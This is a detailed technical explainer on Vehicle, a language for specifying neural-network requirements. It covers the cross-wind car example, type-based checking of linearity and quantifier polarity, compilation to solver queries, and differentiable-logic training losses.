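# The Vehicle specification language for neural networks: design, semantics and compilation

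## What problem does Vehicle address, and what does a specification look like?

Vehicle is a programming language for stating what a neural network must do. A user writes the requirement once, in a text file called the specification, and the Vehicle compiler translates it for machine-learning frameworks, which train networks; solvers, which check them; and theorem provers, which people use to prove things about the larger systems that contain networks. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) presented the first version, which came from three Scottish universities.

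Here, a neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another, using many adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower a loss function, a formula that measures how large the network's errors are. A low loss on the training examples does not guarantee a low loss on other inputs. Given a set of constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, a solver such as Marabou searches for an input that meets them or shows that none exists. If the constraints describe bad behaviour and no input meets them, the network cannot behave in that way. A theorem prover such as Agda or Rocq is more general but far less automatic. A person writes the proof, which can be about almost any mathematical object, and the computer checks each step.

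Training a network to meet a requirement, checking it against that requirement, and then relying on it in a proof about a whole system takes three tools that have no common language. The training framework needs numerical code, Marabou needs a list of inequalities over variables with names like x0 and y0, and Agda needs a logical statement in its own notation. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual practice is to write the requirement separately for each tool and judge informally that the three versions mean the same thing. A wrong sign in one version could leave a network trained for one requirement and checked against another, and none of the tools would detect the mismatch. VNN-LIB, the standard file format for solver queries, only addresses differences between solvers, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports serious shortcomings in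 its first version.

### The car in the cross-wind

The Vehicle papers explain the language through one small problem, adapted from a 1990 exercise by Boyer, Green and Moore. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while a cross-wind pushes it sideways. A sensor measures how far the car is from the centre line. At each time step, the controller takes the current and previous readings and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

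There is no cap on the wind speed itself, only on how fast it changes, so the controller may have to hold the car against a very strong wind with nothing to go on but two noisy readings. The safety proof needs the controller to meet this condition whenever both readings lie within 3.25 of the centre:

|output + 2·current − previous| < 1.25

The expression 2·current − previous equals the current reading plus the distance the car has just drifted, which gives an estimate of where the car will be one step later if nothing changes. The condition therefore requires the sum of this estimate and the controller's output to be within 1.25 of zero.

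A formula could do this without a network, since setting the output to previous − 2·current makes the left-hand side exactly zero. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledged this in 2022, calling their controller, which had three layers and over 20,000 nodes, "complete overkill" for the task. They wanted a network too big to represent inside a theorem prover and a problem simple enough to explain.

### Three lemmas and the embedding gap

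The 2025 paper describes the problem in general terms. An ordinary program s needs a function on quantities that people understand, such as metres, degrees or pictures, which make up the problem space. A network f works on scaled, unitless numbers, which make up its input space. Programmers therefore put an embedding function e before the network to convert the quantities into these numbers, and an unembedding function u after it to convert the results back. The program then uses u ∘ f ∘ e, which applies e first, then f, then u. In the car example, e maps readings between −4 and 4 metres onto the range from 0 to 1, and u leaves the output unchanged.

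Daggitt and colleagues distinguish three statements. The system property Ψ concerns the whole program: the car stays on the road. The problem-space property Φ is what the program needs from its controller, here the condition with 1.25 in it. The network property Ξ is what Φ amounts to for the bare network, without e and u. A proof of Ψ then splits into three lemmas:

- System lemma: for every function h, if Φ(h) then Ψ(s(h)).
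- Linking lemma: for every network g, if Ξ(g) then Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e).
- Network lemma: Ξ(f), for the actual trained network f.

Chained together, they give Ψ(s(u ∘ f ∘ e)).

The system lemma does not involve the network, and people have decades of practice in proving such lemmas with theorem provers. Finding the right Φ may take expertise in the subject, but it requires no new method. The network lemma calls for a specialised solver. According to the 2025 paper, the largest network verified purely inside a theorem prover had a few hundred neurons, while specialised solvers had handled networks with millions.

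Neither tool is well suited to proving the linking lemma. Solvers cannot reason about the arbitrary computation that e and u may contain, or about problem-space data that are discrete rather than continuous. A theorem prover can express all of that, but someone would first have to write Ξ in it by hand, and Ξ is hard to read. Even for the car, it is 2.75 < 16x0 − 8x1 + y0 < 5.25, for x0 and x1 between 0.09375 and 0.90625, with no visible reference to the road or to metres. With an image as input, there would be thousands of such variables. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to establish the linking lemma.

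In Vehicle, the user states Φ, e and u in the problem space, and the compiler derives Ξ, so nobody should have to write Ξ by hand. The linking lemma then depends on the compiler deriving Ξ correctly.

Several research tools, which compete every year, take a more automatic approach than splitting the proof up. They model the car, the wind and the network together for some number of steps and compute which states the system can reach. Daggitt (2026), in the June talk *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, objects that such an analysis covers only finitely many steps and slows down rapidly as their number grows. The split proof can establish that the car never leaves the road, which is a claim about all future steps.

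### The specification, piece by piece

As printed in 2025, the car's specification contains slips. It declares an index called `currentPosition` and then uses `currentSensor`, and it builds the scaled input with `forall` where the language needs `foreach`. With these put right, and with `Real`, the number type in the current tutorial, in place of the older `Rat`, the file opens with two types:

```
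type Input  = Tensor Real [2]
type Output = Tensor Real [1]
```

A tensor is an array of numbers, and the figures in square brackets give its size in each dimension. `Input` is thus a list of two numbers and `Output` a list of one. The compiler has to know these sizes in advance, which lets its type checker reject an index that is out of range. Next come readable names for the positions in the lists, counting from zero:

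```
currentSensor  = 0
previousSensor = 1
velocity       = 0
```

The controller itself gets a name and a type but no definition:

```
@network
controller : Input -> Output
```

The user supplies the actual network when running the compiler, as a file in ONNX, a format that most machine-learning frameworks can produce. The same specification can therefore serve for one candidate network after another. The embedding function e is an ordinary definition:

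```
normalise : Input -> Input
normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4) / 8
```

Here `x ! i` is element i of x, and `foreach` builds a new tensor by giving a value for each index. A reading of −4 metres becomes 0 and a reading of 4 metres becomes 1. u changes nothing, so it does not need a separate line.

The type checker does not catch a missing `normalise`, because raw metres and scaled numbers both have the type `Input`. The Vehicle tutorial gives unscaled inputs a separate type name, but it is only a synonym to help the reader. A version of the same car specification in Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda* passes metres to the controller without normalising them. That is correct for a network trained on metres but wrong for one trained on scaled inputs, and only the person who wrote the specification knows which kind the file contains.

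The same page has a compact way to say that both readings lie within 3.25 of the centre, where the 2025 paper spells out the two bounds separately:

```
safeInput : Input -> Bool
safeInput x = forall i . -3.25 <= x ! i <= 3.25
```

`Bool` is the type of true-or-false values. The condition on the controller's output follows, with `change` as a local name for the change in velocity:

```
safeOutput : Input -> Bool
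safeOutput x =
  let change = controller (normalise x) ! velocity in
  -1.25 < change + 2 * x ! currentSensor - x ! previousSensor < 1.25
```

The argument is the unscaled input, in metres. Scaling happens only at the point where the network receives its numbers, so an engineer who knows about cars and nothing about neural networks can read the last line and check it. The statement to verify comes at the end:

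```
@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

The arrow `=>` means "implies". The `forall` in `safeInput` runs over two indices, but this one runs over every possible pair of real numbers. There are infinitely many pairs, so testing could never cover them all. The part before the arrow restricts the inputs to the range the network is meant for. The *Quantifiers* page of Vehicle's 2026 manual warns that without this restriction, users will get spurious counterexamples.

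Working in the problem space also pays off when a property fails. The tutorial's main example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that consists of 45 networks. Each network scores five possible instructions, and the lowest score wins. One of its properties is that "clear of conflict" must not win when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. For one of the 45 networks Vehicle reports that the property fails and prints a situation that breaks it, with the other aircraft 1,799.99 metres away and 0.057 radians off dead ahead. (The printed heading, 3.099997 radians, is a hair under the 3.10 that the specification sets as a minimum. It looks like a rounding error.)

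### The rest of the language

Two more annotations bring in values from outside the specification. `@parameter` declares a single value that the user supplies at compile time, such as how large a disturbance a network must tolerate. `@dataset` does the same for data too large to type into the file. The user writes only the types in the specification. An earlier edition of the Vehicle manual also describes parameters that the compiler can infer. If a specification declares a dataset of inputs and a dataset of labels, both of size n, the compiler can take n from the files, so the user need not update it when the data grow. The current manual, Vehicle's *Specification language*, still has a chapter on each annotation.

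The quantifiers `forall` and `exists` are first-class, meaning they can appear wherever a true-or-false expression can: inside a function, inside another quantifier, or in the condition of an `if`. The compiler expands a quantifier over a finite collection into a list of cases. According to the manual, quantifiers over infinite sets are fully supported for training and export to theorem provers, but only partially for verification. Verification is limited because the solvers cannot handle every combination of quantifiers.

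Functions may take other functions as arguments, and Vehicle's *Functions* page also describes anonymous functions. The page neither describes nor explicitly forbids recursion, in which a function calls itself. Declared functions can be used "later in the specification", and definitions that never stop unfolding would be of little use in a file that the compiler has to unfold into finitely many inequalities.

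Vehicle is a separate language because, according to Daggitt, the obvious approach of writing a library inside an existing theorem prover fails for six reasons. Loading a network may crash the prover, and provers are too slow to compile requirements with millions of variables. They offer no way to target the custom chips on which many networks end up running, and no connection to training libraries. A library would benefit only one prover's users. Machine-learning engineers, who could use the training and the counterexample search, are also unlikely to want to work in a prover. Faster provers might weaken some of these objections, but a library would still be tied to a single prover.

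### Related tools and the limits of application

DNNV and CAISAR also give users a language for stating what networks must do. Daggitt and colleagues, who developed Vehicle, say that both focus on making solvers interchangeable, and that neither closes the embedding gap or covers training. For DNNV, they are the only source for this assessment.

CAISAR's release notes support the point about solvers. One announcement adds support for several solvers and for VNN-LIB, after which connecting another solver that reads VNN-LIB should take edits to two small files. The claim about the embedding gap is less clear-cut. Before version 2.0, CAISAR could express requirements on several networks at once but could not turn them into solver queries. According to *Update changelog* (Girard-Satabin, 2024), version 2.0 solved this by generating a new network file with parts of the specification built into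 the network. A scaling step like `normalise` is plain arithmetic, so it seems that CAISAR could build it into the network in the same way. If so, CAISAR would cover some of the same ground as Vehicle by extending the network to fit the requirement, whereas Vehicle rewrites the requirement to fit the network's inputs.

None of these languages helps someone who cannot say what the network should do. Daggitt and colleagues concede that Vehicle does not easily apply to natural language processing or computer vision, because those fields lack clear criteria of correctness. The car has a usable Φ because the road has edges and the physics is simple, but nobody can write a condition on pixels that defines a picture of a pedestrian. For images, people can instead specify robustness, meaning that a small change in the input should cause only a small change in the output. Vehicle's examples include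 such a specification for handwritten digits, but a network can satisfy it and still be consistently wrong.

### History and use

*Vehicle* (2022), a workshop talk, already set out the aim of a single specification for training, checking and proof. The paper of the same year delivered two of the three connections, to Marabou and to Agda. By 2025 the compiler also produced loss functions for TensorFlow, and a Rocq connection was nearly complete. Daggitt's 2026 talk lists Rocq, Isabelle, Agda and Imandra as theorem provers, PyTorch and TensorFlow for training, and VNN-LIB 2.0 as the query format. Vehicle also has a tutorial and a manual. In mid-June 2026 the newest numbered manual on its documentation site was for version 0.25.1. The language is still changing, for example from `Rat` to `Real`, so code from the older papers may need small repairs.

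The only figures on uptake are the project's own. In a June 2026 talk, Daggitt counted 22 contributors from 7 universities. The users he named were the Cambridge research division of the oil-services company Schlumberger, the theorem-proving company Imandra, and verification courses at the University of Edinburgh. He listed a network intrusion detector, a drug-delivery system and a drone controller as real-world applications. Grant Passmore of Imandra is among the contributors shown in the talk, so Imandra is not an independent adopter.

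## How does the type checker catch errors and decide what a solver can handle?

The Vehicle compiler checks the types in a specification before it generates any output. A type describes what an expression can stand for, such as a number, a true-or-false value or a list of two numbers. The check finds ordinary mistakes, such as a list of the wrong length. With a different set of rules, the same checker determines whether a solver can handle the specification and, if not, which lines cause the problem.

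### Tensor shapes and the core rules

Vehicle's types are dependent, meaning they can contain values. In `Tensor Real [2]` the 2 is a value, so a list of two numbers and a list of three have different types. The type of an index also includes a size. `Index 2` contains only 0 and 1, so the compiler can reject `x ! 2` when `x` is a list of two numbers.

The car specification, as Daggitt and colleagues printed it in 2025, contains such an error. It declares `safeOutput` as a function on `Output`, a list of one number, although its argument is really the pair of sensor readings. The body passes this argument to `normalise`, which expects two numbers, and then looks up position 1, which a list of length one does not have. The typing rules reject both uses. They also reject the misplaced `forall` in `normalise`, because `forall` produces a true-or-false value and the declared result is a list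 of numbers.

*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) gives the rules for tensors. Adding, multiplying or comparing two tensors requires them to have the same shape. Stacking three tensors of shape [2] gives one of shape [3, 2], and looking up a position in the result gives a tensor of shape [2]. A network accepts only tensors of its declared input shape and returns tensors of its declared output shape.

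The rules for whole declarations are short. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, set them out as follows:

- A function has a type and a definition, and the definition must have that type.
- A network has only a type, which must lead from a tensor of real numbers to a tensor of real numbers.
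- A property must be a `Bool`.
- A parameter may have any type.

A network that returned a word would be a type error, so the user has to write the step from numbers to words as an ordinary function. A function's argument must have the type that the function expects. The type of the result may depend on the argument's value. For example, if a function takes a number n and returns a list of n zeros, applying it to 5 gives a result of type "list of length 5".

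A specification that passes these checks has a definite meaning, called its "standard semantics". *Compiling higher-order specifications to SMT solvers* (Daggitt, Atkey and colleagues, 2023) defines this meaning by reading the language as plain mathematics. Each type denotes a set and each expression a value. `+` denotes addition, `and` denotes conjunction, and `forall` makes a claim about every member of a set. A property becomes true or false only once someone supplies the network. The language has no recursion, and its numbers are exact.

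### What a solver accepts

A specification can be free of type errors and still be something a solver can't handle. Neural network solvers generally accept some part of quantifier-free linear real arithmetic. A query in this fragment contains no `forall` or `exists`, and its constraints may add variables and multiply them by constants, but may not multiply one variable by another.

As Daggitt and colleagues made Vehicle more expressive, they found it increasingly easy to write specifications that fall outside this fragment. Their example starts with a function that asserts that some input x makes a network f produce the value y:

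```
inRange : Real -> Bool
inRange y = exists x . f x == y
```

A user can then write two properties with it:

```
zeroAndOneInRange = inRange 0 and inRange 1
surjective        = forall y . inRange y
```

For `zeroAndOneInRange`, the solver needs only a single search for numbers a and b such that f a = 0 and f b = 1. `surjective` means that f can produce every number. Each of the infinitely many values of y needs its own x, so no single set of values can prove it. The usual way to check a `forall` is to search for a counterexample, but here that would be a y that no x produces, and confirming it would mean ruling out infinitely many values of x. This pattern is called quantifier alternation, and no quantifier-free set of queries is equivalent to this property.

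`inRange` causes a problem only when someone puts a `forall` around it, perhaps in another part of a long file.

A language designer could exclude such cases in the grammar. Liquid Haskell and Cryptol, two existing verification languages, do not offer `exists` as an ordinary construct, so users cannot write `surjective` in them, but they also cannot write `inRange`, which is usually harmless. Restricting the grammar works badly for linearity, because almost every language has multiplication. It also works poorly for a language with several backends. Agda can handle alternating quantifiers, so a grammar restricted to suit Marabou would needlessly limit Agda users.

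A tool can also let users write anything, then normalise the specification and check the result. Normalising here means replacing every function call with the function's definition until no calls remain. The front end of Z3, a widely used general-purpose solver, works this way. The check is exact, but the expanded formula no longer shows where its parts came from. In one test by Daggitt and colleagues, Z3 reported non-linear arithmetic at line 5 of a program whose only multiplication was in a function on line 3. The verification language F* did worse with alternating quantifiers. Its error message did not mention the alternation and suggested raising the resource limits, which would not have helped.

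One could fix this by attaching a history to every part of the expanded formula. Daggitt and colleagues suspect that the histories would take too much memory for very large specifications, though they offer no measurements. Their other objection seems stronger to me. Normalisation needs the whole program, whereas a type checker can check an unfinished specification or a library of definitions separately.

 

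### Linearity and polarity

The 2023 design tracks the linearity and polarity of every expression. Linearity describes how the expression uses quantified variables in arithmetic, and polarity describes which quantifiers it contains and how they nest.

| Class | What the expression contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Linearity** | | |
| Constant (C) | only constants | 3/2 + 1 ≤ 10 |
| Linear (L) | sums of variables and constant multiples of them | ∃x. 0 ≤ 2x ∧ 3x ≤ 1 |
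| Non-linear (N) | products of variables | ∃x. x³ + 5x² − 1 ≥ x |
| **Polarity** | | |
| Unquantified (U) | no quantifiers | 1 + 1 ≤ 2² |
| Existential (∃) | only "there exists" | ∃x. f(x) ≥ 7 |
| Universal (∀) | only "for all" | ∀x. f(x) ≥ 7 |
| Parallel (P) | both, side by side | (∀x. f(x) ≥ 0) ∧ (∃x. f(x) ≥ 5) |
| Alternating (A) | both, one inside the other | ∀y. ∃x. f(x) = y |

A property is suitable for the solver unless it is non-linear or alternating. An existential property can go to the solver almost unchanged. The compiler negates a universal property, and the solver searches for a counterexample. For instance, to check that raising one input never lowers the output, the solver searches for two sets of inputs that differ only in that input, where the set with the higher value gives a lower output. The compiler splits a parallel property into separate queries. The car's `safe` property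 is linear and universal.

The compiler records the classes in the types. `Real` becomes a family of three types, `Real C`, `Real L` and `Real N`, and `Bool` a family of fifteen, one for each combination of linearity and polarity. For example, `Bool L ∀` is the type of a linear, universal statement. Users neither see nor write these classes. Daggitt and colleagues' 2022 version of the language instead had a separate visible type, `Prop`, for statements that Vehicle could not decide itself, and every quantifier returned a `Prop`.

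Each built-in operation has a rule that gives the class of its result. A sum has the highest class among its parts, in the order C < L < N. Multiplying a number by a constant keeps its class, while multiplying two linear numbers gives a non-linear one. Joining an existential statement to a universal one with `and` gives a parallel statement. `not` swaps ∃ and ∀, because "not every x" means "some x does not", and keeps the other three polarities the same. `=>` treats its left-hand side as if it had a `not` in front. A `forall` over an unquantified or universal statement gives a universal one, and over anything else an alternating one. The rule for `exists` is the same, with "existential" in place of "universal".

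A search for keywords would miss cases that these rules catch. This expression contains no `exists`:

```
forall y . not forall x . f x != y
```

The comparison is unquantified. The inner `forall` makes it universal, the `not` turns that into existential, and the outer `forall` makes the whole expression alternating. The expression is another way of writing `surjective`.

Conversely, a property can contain both `forall` and `exists` and still count as universal, as `forall x . exists (i : Index 5) . f x ! i <= 1` does. The `exists` ranges over only five positions and expands into five cases joined by `or`, so it leaves the polarity unchanged, as does the `forall i` in the car's `safeInput`.

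### From missing classes to an error message

Since users write plain `Real` and `Bool`, the compiler has to infer the classes. It takes one declaration at a time and goes through five steps, shown here for `inRange`:

1. It inserts a placeholder, or meta-variable, for each missing class. `Real -> Bool` becomes `Real ?0 -> Bool ?1 ?2`.
2. It checks the definition and collects constraints that relate the unknown classes to each other. The comparison `f x == y` has polarity U, and the `exists` in front of it adds the constraint that ?2 is the result of putting an `exists` over U.
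3. It solves what it can, which gives ?2 = ∃. The linearity of `y`, ?0, stays open because it depends on the caller: `y` is constant in `inRange 0` and linear in `forall y . inRange y`.
4. It adds constraints that will record each later call of `inRange`. They leave the classes as they are and serve only the error messages.
5. It generalises: whatever is still open becomes a parameter of the function's type, with the unsolved constraints attached. Each call of `inRange` then fills in its own values.

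The type checker can postpone solving a linearity or polarity constraint until it has the missing information, but these constraints never fail, because every combination of classes has a result. `surjective` therefore passes the type check, with polarity A. After type checking, the compiler examines the type of each property and does not make queries from any property whose type contains N or A.

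To explain the refusal, the compiler uses a trace attached to each class. The ∃ in the type of `inRange` comes with the position of the `exists` in the file. The call adds an entry to the trace, and the outer `forall` completes it. The user then reads that the inner quantifier is the `exists` on line 2, that it reaches the property through the call to `inRange`, and that it alternates with the `forall` on line 7. (The printed message places the call on line 1, where there is only a type signature. It should be on the same line as the `forall`.)

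The error message for a non-linear specification traces both factors of the multiplication that caused the error. If a property uses `square x`, with `square y = y * y` defined elsewhere, the message shows that the quantified `x` is passed to `square` and ends up on both sides of the `*`. The traces also follow functions passed as arguments. In one example, a `forall` inside a function `g` becomes an `exists` only because a second function takes `g` as an argument and negates its result, and the message shows this in six steps. Daggitt and colleagues use examples to compare their messages with those of Z3 and F*, but they did not test them on users.

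### Acceptable specifications that the analysis refuses

The analysis under-approximates what a solver can handle: whatever it accepts is compilable, but it also refuses some specifications that would have been fine. The example in the 2023 paper is

```
forall x . [x * x, 0] ! 1 <= 1
```

This picks the second element of the list, 0, and so amounts to 0 ≤ 1. But all the elements of a list share one type, and `x * x` makes that type non-linear. The checker does no algebra either, so it also counts `x * x - x * x >= 0` as non-linear. (Another of the paper's examples, a product of two `if` expressions, seems to be a mistake. When its x is above zero, it really does multiply y by itself.)

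Daggitt and colleagues describe two ways to handle such specifications. The strict approach rejects them, on the grounds that they are fragile and the user can always rewrite them in a form that passes. The lenient approach normalises first and runs the analysis only when normalisation hits a problem. Every valid specification then compiles, but the explanation of a problem is occasionally inaccurate. Vehicle seems to have taken the lenient approach. Daggitt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the compiler explains a rejection by replacing all types with meta-variables and checking the specification again. These explanations matter because some of their specifications exceed 300 lines.

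The limits have loosened slightly since 2023. The 2023 rules required the condition of an `if` to be linear and unquantified, but by 2025 the solver backend could handle quantifiers there. The 2026 revision of Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey's algorithm also allows non-linear constraints on problem-space variables, although few network solvers can use them. Alternating quantifiers still can't be handled, because the solvers and VNN-LIB only support queries about whether a satisfying assignment exists.

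### The verified normalisation

After a specification passes type checking, the compiler turns it into a formula without functions. The 2023 paper describes doing this through normalisation by evaluation, which runs the specification like a program but keeps quantified variables as symbols. For example, evaluating `2 * (x + 1)` gives the expression 2x + 2 instead of a number. The classes determine the form of each result. A `Real C` evaluates to a number, a `Real L` to a linear expression, and a `Real N` to a dummy value with no content. The dummy value is safe because the typing rules keep non-linear numbers out of the final constraints.

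Two constructs need special treatment, because a linear expression can contain neither of them. One is an `if` in the middle of some arithmetic. The procedure moves it outwards until it reaches a comparison, and there replaces it with `and` and `or`. For example, `(if x > 0 then x else 0) <= 1` becomes

(x > 0 ∧ x ≤ 1) ∨ (x ≤ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ 1)

The other is a network application such as `f e`. The procedure introduces one variable equal to `e` and another equal to the network's output for it, then replaces `f e` with the output variable. Marabou's input format requires this separation anyway.

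Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the procedure always finishes and produces a well-formed formula. They also proved that this formula is satisfiable exactly when the original specification is, under the standard semantics and for every possible function f. The proof uses a rather small model, limited to linear, existential specifications in which f takes one rational number and returns one. The paper calls universal and parallel specifications "minor extensions" but does not include them. The proof starts from specifications whose classes are already in place, so it does not cover the five inference steps or the error messages. It also does not cover the compiler's Haskell code or the later step that rewrites problem-space variables in terms of the network's inputs and outputs.

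### One checker, several sets of rules

By 2026 the linearity and polarity analysis was one use of a more general mechanism. Daggitt and colleagues describe a Haskell implementation in which the program's syntax tree does not fix the set of built-in operations. To add an analysis, a developer defines a new set and supplies two functions, without changing the rest of the checker. `convertBuiltin` maps each standard operation, such as `and` or `<=`, to its counterpart in the new set, and `typeBuiltin` gives the type of each counterpart.

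The checker is bidirectional. When it already has a type, such as the declared result of a function, it checks the expression against that type; otherwise it infers the type from the expression. For each declaration, it converts the built-ins, checks types, solves constraints, substitutes the solutions and then generalises over what remains, much as in the `inRange` example.

The type checker first checks every specification using the standard built-ins, which catches shape errors. Each backend then needs its own analysis. For solvers, the checker analyzes linearity and polarity. For training, it separates the differentiable parts of a specification from the rest, and for theorem provers it decides which `Bool` expressions become Booleans and which become propositions. Because these analyses share a checker, adding one requires only new rules, but a bug in the shared code could affect all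 three backends.

After checking the declarations, the compiler monomorphises the specification. It makes a separate copy of each general definition for every concrete type the specification uses it with, and replaces overloaded operations with specific ones. For example, if a specification uses a general helper function on lists of length 2 and length 5, the compiler makes a separate function for each length. The training and solver backends need this step because they don't support general definitions or overloading. Daggitt and colleagues add that the simpler output lowers the risk of a specification meaning different things in Vehicle and in a theorem prover.

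The underlying type theory has also changed. The 2023 paper used a variant of System F, a standard calculus in which functions can take types as arguments but types cannot depend on ordinary values, with a separate level for sizes and classes. Daggitt and colleagues chose it as the smallest system that was powerful enough, but noted in a footnote that dependent types might make the theory simpler in practice. In the 2026 core language, types are themselves expressions and a tensor's shape is an ordinary list of numbers. The 2023 Agda theorem therefore concerns the earlier calculus, not the one the compiler now uses.

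## How does one specification become solver queries and a training loss?

Once a specification has passed the type checker, the compiler can translate it into solver queries or a training loss.

### From "for all" to a search

The car's property is universal, so the compiler negates it and the solver searches for a pair of readings that breaks it. Let p0 and p1 be the current and previous readings in metres, x0 and x1 the scaled numbers that the network receives, and y0 its output. A counterexample needs p0 and p1 between −3.25 and 3.25, and one of these two conditions:

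- y0 + 2p0 − p1 ≤ −1.25
- y0 + 2p0 − p1 ≥ 1.25

VNN-LIB has no variables for metres. Its variables stand for a network's inputs and outputs and, since version 2.0, for values inside the network. With a general-purpose solver such as Z3, the compiler could keep p0 and add an equation that links it to x0. For a network solver, it has to remove p0 altogether. The specification defines x0 as (p0 + 4)/8, so p0 = 8x0 − 4, and likewise p1 = 8x1 − 4. Substituting these gives 2p0 − p1 = 16x0 − 8x1 − 4, and the two conditions become two queries:

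- 16x0 − 8x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75
- 16x0 − 8x1 + y0 ≥ 5.25

Both queries also require x0 and x1 to lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625, which are the scaled versions of −3.25 and 3.25 metres. The property holds if neither query has a solution.

Suppose the solver found x0 = x1 = 0.5 with y0 = 2, which satisfies the second query because 8 − 4 + 2 = 6. Vehicle would convert x0 and x1 back to two readings of 0 metres. The user would learn that the controller gives the car a sideways push of 2 when both readings put it on the centre line.

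### Query formats and solvers

Solver queries get very long when written by hand. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of robustness for an image classifier, which takes one line of mathematics and a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Users of VNN-LIB also have to negate "for all" statements themselves.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumed a single network with one input and one output, so it could not directly express properties such as monotonicity, which compares a network's outputs on two inputs. As Roy and colleagues describe, people worked around this by merging several copies of a network into one file. The solver then could not reuse what it had derived about one copy for another, and the file it checked was not the file in use. Version 1.0 also had no formal syntax, so solvers ended up with incompatible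 variants. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version on 14 December 2025. Version 2.0 allows several networks in one query, and a query can declare that two of them are the same file.

Vehicle can write queries in VNN-LIB or in Marabou's own format, but Marabou is the only solver it can run itself, according to *Verifying a specification* in the Vehicle 0.26.1 manual. Users can run another solver on the VNN-LIB files, but the manual does not explain how to import the results into Vehicle. Vehicle does not check whether the solver supports the network's layer types.

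### The query algorithm

Substitution is easy for the car, which has two readings and one network call. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey published a general algorithm in 2024, and their 2026 revision targets VNN-LIB 2.0. After negating any outer `forall`, the revised algorithm works as follows:

1. It moves each `not` inwards until it reaches a comparison, so `not (a < b)` becomes `a >= b`.
2. It splits the formula into cases. An `or` adds the cases on its two sides together. An `and` combines every case on the left with every case on the right, so three cases on each side give nine.
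3. As in the 2023 procedure, it replaces each network application `f e` with an output variable y and records the equation x = e for a fresh input variable x.
4. For each problem-space variable, it looks for an equation that gives the variable's value and substitutes that value everywhere.
5. It merges duplicate network applications.
6. It breaks the remaining comparisons between tensors into comparisons between single numbers and writes out the queries.

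Step 4 first looks for equations between whole tensors. In a robustness specification, the network's input is an image plus a perturbation, so x = image + perturbation. The algorithm rearranges this to perturbation = x − image in one operation, however many pixels there are. If it finds no such equation, it splits the tensor into rows and, if necessary, into single elements.

Step 5 removes redundant copies of the network that step 3 creates. For `exists a . f a > 0 and f a < 1`, step 3 creates two copies where one would do, and each extra copy can increase the solving time exponentially. Looking for identical expressions would miss some duplicates, because `f u` and `f v` are also equal if the specification includes the constraint `u == v` elsewhere. The algorithm therefore eliminates the problem-space variables first, then uses the equations to find which inputs must be equal.

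A property can need several queries, which Daggitt and colleagues describe as the leaves of a tree whose other nodes are "and" or "or". Vehicle runs the solver on the queries and uses the tree to work out whether the whole property is true. For the car, the tree has two leaves.

### Compilation times and limits

Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey timed the compiler on a laptop processor, taking the mean of ten runs and leaving out the time for type checking. The compiler turned all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in 0.470 seconds. For robustness and monotonicity, they varied the number of network inputs from 100 to 6,000, and compilation time grew in proportion. No compiler could do better, because the size of the queries grows at the same rate. When they changed the compiler to always work element by element instead of solving for whole tensors, compilation soon became impractical for robustness,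 even for fairly small networks.

These are compilation times for three specifications, and the solver's work comes on top. According to Vehicle's manual, solving can take hours or days.

In the worst case, the algorithm must solve for every element separately, and each of those steps can involve every other element. For a flat list of 6,000 inputs, that is about 36 million operations instead of 6,000. This estimate leaves out the number of cases from step 2, which can grow exponentially. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey argue that solving the resulting queries would then take far longer than generating them.

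Compilation can fail because of alternating quantifiers, and it also fails when the algorithm cannot recover the problem-space variables from the network's inputs. Suppose a network's only input is x = a + b, where a and b are each between 0 and 1. Solving for b gives b = x − a, but no equation is left for a, so the algorithm as published stops with an error. The constraints reduce to 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, which Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a standard way of removing variables from inequalities, would find. The 2025 paper lists that technique as part of the compiler, so the implementation may accept more specifications than the published algorithm does.

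### Turning a property into a loss

Networks trained only on data often fail the solver's check. In the Vehicle tutorial chapter *Property-Driven Training*, a small classifier of clothing images was verifiably robust on 413 of 500 images at the smallest perturbation tested. As the permitted perturbation grew, the number fell to 149, then 19, then zero. Vehicle's training backend is meant to improve these figures, but the chapter reports none for a retrained network.

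A true-or-false property is no use to a training algorithm directly. Most small changes to the weights leave a false property false, so nothing indicates which changes helped. A differentiable logic replaces truth with a number. For the requirement that an output f be greater than 2, the number could be 2 − f, which is positive while the requirement fails and shrinks as f rises. (The tutorial prints f − 2, which would push f the wrong way.)

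DL2, published by Fischer and colleagues in 2019, is one of the earliest differentiable logics and one of those that Vehicle offers. In a slightly simplified form, its rules are:

- a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), the amount by which a exceeds b
- `and` becomes addition
- `or` becomes multiplication

A value of 0 means true. Suppose the car's current reading is 1, the previous reading is 0 and the controller outputs 0.5. The expression in the safety condition then equals 0.5 + 2·1 − 0 = 2.5. This exceeds the upper bound by 1.25 and satisfies the lower bound, so the loss is 1.25 + 0 = 1.25. Lowering the output by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.1, so training can reduce the loss by adjusting the output in that direction. The loss reaches 0 at an output of −0.75, where the expression equals 1.25. The property is still false there because it requires a value below 1.25, but the simplified rules do not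 distinguish < from ≤.

In the product logic, which Daggitt used as the example in the 2026 talk, values range from 0 (true) to 1 (false). The table compares it with DL2 and the Gödel logic, with all three written here so that 0 means true.

| | DL2 | Product | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of values | 0 and above | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| `a and b` | a + b | a + b − ab | the larger of a and b |
| `a or b` | ab | ab | the smaller of a and b |
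| `a and a`, if a = 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

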